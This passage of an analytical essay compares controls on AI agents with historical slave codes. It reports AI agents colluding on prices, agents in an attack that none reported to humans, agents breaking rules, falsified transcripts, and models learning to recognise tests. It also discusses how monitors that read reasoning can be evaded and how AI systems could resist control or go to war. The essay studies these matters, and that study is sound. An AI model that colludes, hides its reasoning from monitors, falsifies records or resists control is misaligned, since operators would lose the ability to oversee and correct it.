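| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10 percent |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7 percent |
| Patient agents running a larger and a smaller model | 21 percent |
| Three patient agents | 36 percent |
| Four patient agents | 11 percent |
| Five patient agents | 3 percent |

Differences in aims and information weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Lee's results also cast doubt on mixing models as a remedy. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than unmixed ones, although a market with one seller from each company was less collusive. In unmixed markets of four identical sellers, cheap models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek captured 79, 72 and 24 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. OpenAI's model captured none, because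 its prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

Operators can also change what the agents see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round from a full record of past prices, including their rivals'. Agents that revised their pricing only periodically, working from summaries, moved toward the competitive price. The two setups differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

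The evidence on whether telling AI agents not to collude works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models responded to such an instruction. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarizes, forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

Most of these pricing agents could see what the others charged, so they were not fully isolated. In that respect they resemble the people in Granovetter's crowd, who needed only to watch one another. The studies are therefore stronger evidence about agents that can observe the effects of each other's actions, as in a shared market or code base, than about agents that cannot observe each other at all. An operator that inspected only messages would miss collusion that relied on such observation.

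### Informers who are copies

Plots among enslaved people leaked because each recruit decided separately whether to talk. In the earlier model, 500 recruits who each have a 0.5 percent chance of informing have about a 92 percent chance of exposure between them. For copies, the number of recruits matters less than the number of separate decisions, k. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

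If all 500 copies decide alike, k is 1 and the chance falls to 0.5 percent. If the copies form ten groups and those within each group decide alike, perhaps because there are ten kinds of task, the chance is about 5 percent.

Whether copies decide alike depends partly on where the 0.5 percent comes from. Each copy might independently have a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, in which case the chance that at least one of 500 copies reports is still 92 percent. Or the 0.5 percent might reflect the operator's uncertainty about whether the model is one that reports such things. Then either all 500 copies report or none do.

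The agents in the July 2026 attack seem to have fallen between these extremes. None is known to have alerted a human, but Wijk and colleagues found that a few considered it.

The same arithmetic can also favor the operator. Virginia's legislators could hope that freeing Pharoah and Tom would make other people a little more willing to inform, whereas a developer can change what every copy of a model does by training it once. If training raised each copy's chance of reporting collusion to 99 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 99 percent even if all the copies decided alike, and higher if they did not.

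Unlike slaveholders, an operator can also measure in advance how reliably a model reports collusion. If a model reported a staged conspiracy in all of 300 independent tests, the operator could be about 95 percent confident that it would leave fewer than one in a hundred such conspiracies unreported. This estimate applies to real collusion only if that collusion resembles the tests and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Copies of a model also share blind spots, so all of them may fail to report a form of collusion that one copy does not recognize.

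For the same reason, a second report from a copy is weaker evidence than one from a second human witness. The evidence for Gabriel's conspiracy is strong partly because a woman on another plantation gave a separate warning. Copies might all misread a message in the same way, so even 500 matching reports could be false.

### What operators can see and change

Slaveholders could not read anyone's thoughts, and most conversations among enslaved people left no record, whereas operators of AI agents can keep every message the agents send and read much of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*,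 people can use such evidence to test a model before using it, monitor it during use, and investigate afterward.

An investigator can also put a model back into a situation and change one detail. Researchers used a version of this method when they inserted worries about price wars into pricing agents' reasoning. Historians cannot rerun August 30, 1800, without the storm to see what would have happened to Gabriel's conspiracy.

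Operators can also change the model. Slaveholders could threaten, reward or try to persuade people, but a developer can retrain a model and compare the new version with the old one in the same situation. Together, these powers are the strongest reason to expect controls on AI agents to work better than the slave codes did.

AI agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that monitors that read it will miss some misconduct and that future changes in how developers build models could make it less informative. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

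Price collusion is a particular problem because models can collude while reasoning honestly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that reading their reasoning was not a sufficient safeguard. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, though it misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behavior also kept prices above the competitive level, so a monitor that looks for lies could pass both models.

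Models are also becoming able to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

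Even a complete archive can mislead. According to noze's online summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. An operator should therefore keep records that the agents cannot alter. Retraining has a similar weakness, since a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have learned to recognize the tests.

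### What the agents want

Enslaved people on every estate wanted freedom and wanted to protect their families from sale and violence, and no pass law could remove those motives. An AI model's aims come from its training, so a developer may be able to avoid creating an aim that leads to collusion, or to remove it later. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and their reasoning gave no sign that they wanted to be free of the company.

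Training is an imprecise way to set aims, however. The philosopher Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that developers reward certain behavior, and the model may learn a goal that fits the rewards but differs from the one they had in mind. Goldstein adds that power and resources help with almost any goal. An AI system might therefore resist control even though it has no grievance and nobody has mistreated it.

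Having less at stake could also make AI agents harder to deter. Several of OpenAI's agents, for example, volunteered for risky experiments because they expected to fail their own tasks anyway. Enslaved people who revolted risked torture, death and separation from their families, and the authorities displayed the bodies of executed rebels to frighten everyone else. When an operator shuts down an AI instance, the next one usually has no record of it, so stopping a run is better at interrupting collusion than at discouraging it.

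Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have interests. Some hold that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it can feel, and nobody has shown that today's AI systems can. Others hold that sufficiently sophisticated goals and preferences are enough, and some AI agents may already be close to having these. What a model writes about itself is poor evidence either way, because it learned to write from people, who do have wants and fears.

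### The moral objection

Enslaved people were right to resist. Every time a patrol turned back a messenger or an informer exposed a real conspiracy, the slave code succeeded and wronged the people it held in bondage. This is a reason to reject the comparison altogether. Anyone who asks what made a slave code effective is studying the problem slaveholders were trying to solve, and comparing enslaved people to software risks describing them as slaveholders did, as property that might malfunction.

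The objection applies whether or not AI systems have interests. If they have none, comparing them with enslaved people makes slavery seem less terrible than it was. If they do, controlling them may itself be wrong, and the history of slavery should be a warning against it rather than a source of methods.

A defender of the comparison can reply that how a secret leaks doesn't depend on who deserves to keep it. The formula for 500 recruits applies equally to a slave revolt, a price-fixing ring and a plan to rob a bank. Studying the controls also helps explain why revolts were rare without blaming the people who did not revolt. The formerly enslaved men in Higginson's regiment gave betrayal and a lack of arms and organization as the reasons revolts were rare, and taking their answer seriously requires asking how the controls worked.

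This reply is convincing about mechanisms. Using the formula does not require believing that an AI agent is like an enslaved person in any other way, and the historical result should not be applied where the mechanisms differ, as they do for copies. But the reply does not address the worry about AI systems that have interests. If an agent can be wronged, evidence that a control would work is not enough to justify using it.

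### Freedoms and bargains

Some writers propose giving AI systems legal freedoms, or something else they want, instead of relying on controls alone. Goldstein considers future AI systems whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with people's. He thinks existing states may well leave them "systematically enslaved," which would give them a strong incentive to start a civil war.

He asks why the two sides would fight when a bargain could spare both the losses of war. Suppose they are disputing 100 units of resources, the AI systems have a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI systems could then expect 20 units from war and humans 60, so both sides would do better with any bargain that gives the AI systems between 20 and 40.

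Bargaining can still fail. If AI systems put their chance of winning at 60 percent, they will demand at least 50 units, but humans who put that chance at 30 percent will offer no more than 40. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure. A bargain may also collapse if one side is growing stronger, because AI systems that expect to win easily next year cannot credibly promise to keep accepting this year's share. He therefore recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own.

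A related proposal would let AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI system with a lawful way to pursue its goals would have less reason to hide them, and operators could keep other controls in place. One objection is that every legal system forbids something, and an AI system that would gain from a forbidden act would still have reason to plan it in secret. Supporters answer that people with very different aims mostly obey the law because trade usually serves those aims better than crime. For AI systems, that would depend on whether the authorities could catch offenders and whether people still had something worth trading for. Both could become less likely as AI systems become more capable.

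Copying also makes it difficult to give AI systems votes or contracts. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate an AI system and spread the cost of training it over millions of instances. If every instance had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election, while giving each model one vote would require somebody to decide which instance could cast it. A contract would raise the same problem, since the instance that signed it might stop running an hour later.

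Slaveholding governments made bargains too. Britain's treaties with Jamaica's maroons secured their help against rebels but did not free the people still enslaved. A bargain with some AI systems could likewise leave people dependent on those systems to control the others. Goldstein's argument is also mainly about preventing war, whereas enslaved people had a right to freedom whether or not granting it would have made slaveholders safer.

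A much smaller concession may be more useful for the agents that companies run today. Some of OpenAI's agents broke the rules because they thought their tasks were impossible. An operator could give agents credit for honestly reporting that a task appears to be impossible, without settling whether AI systems have rights. The drawback is that some agents might then give up on difficult tasks too soon.
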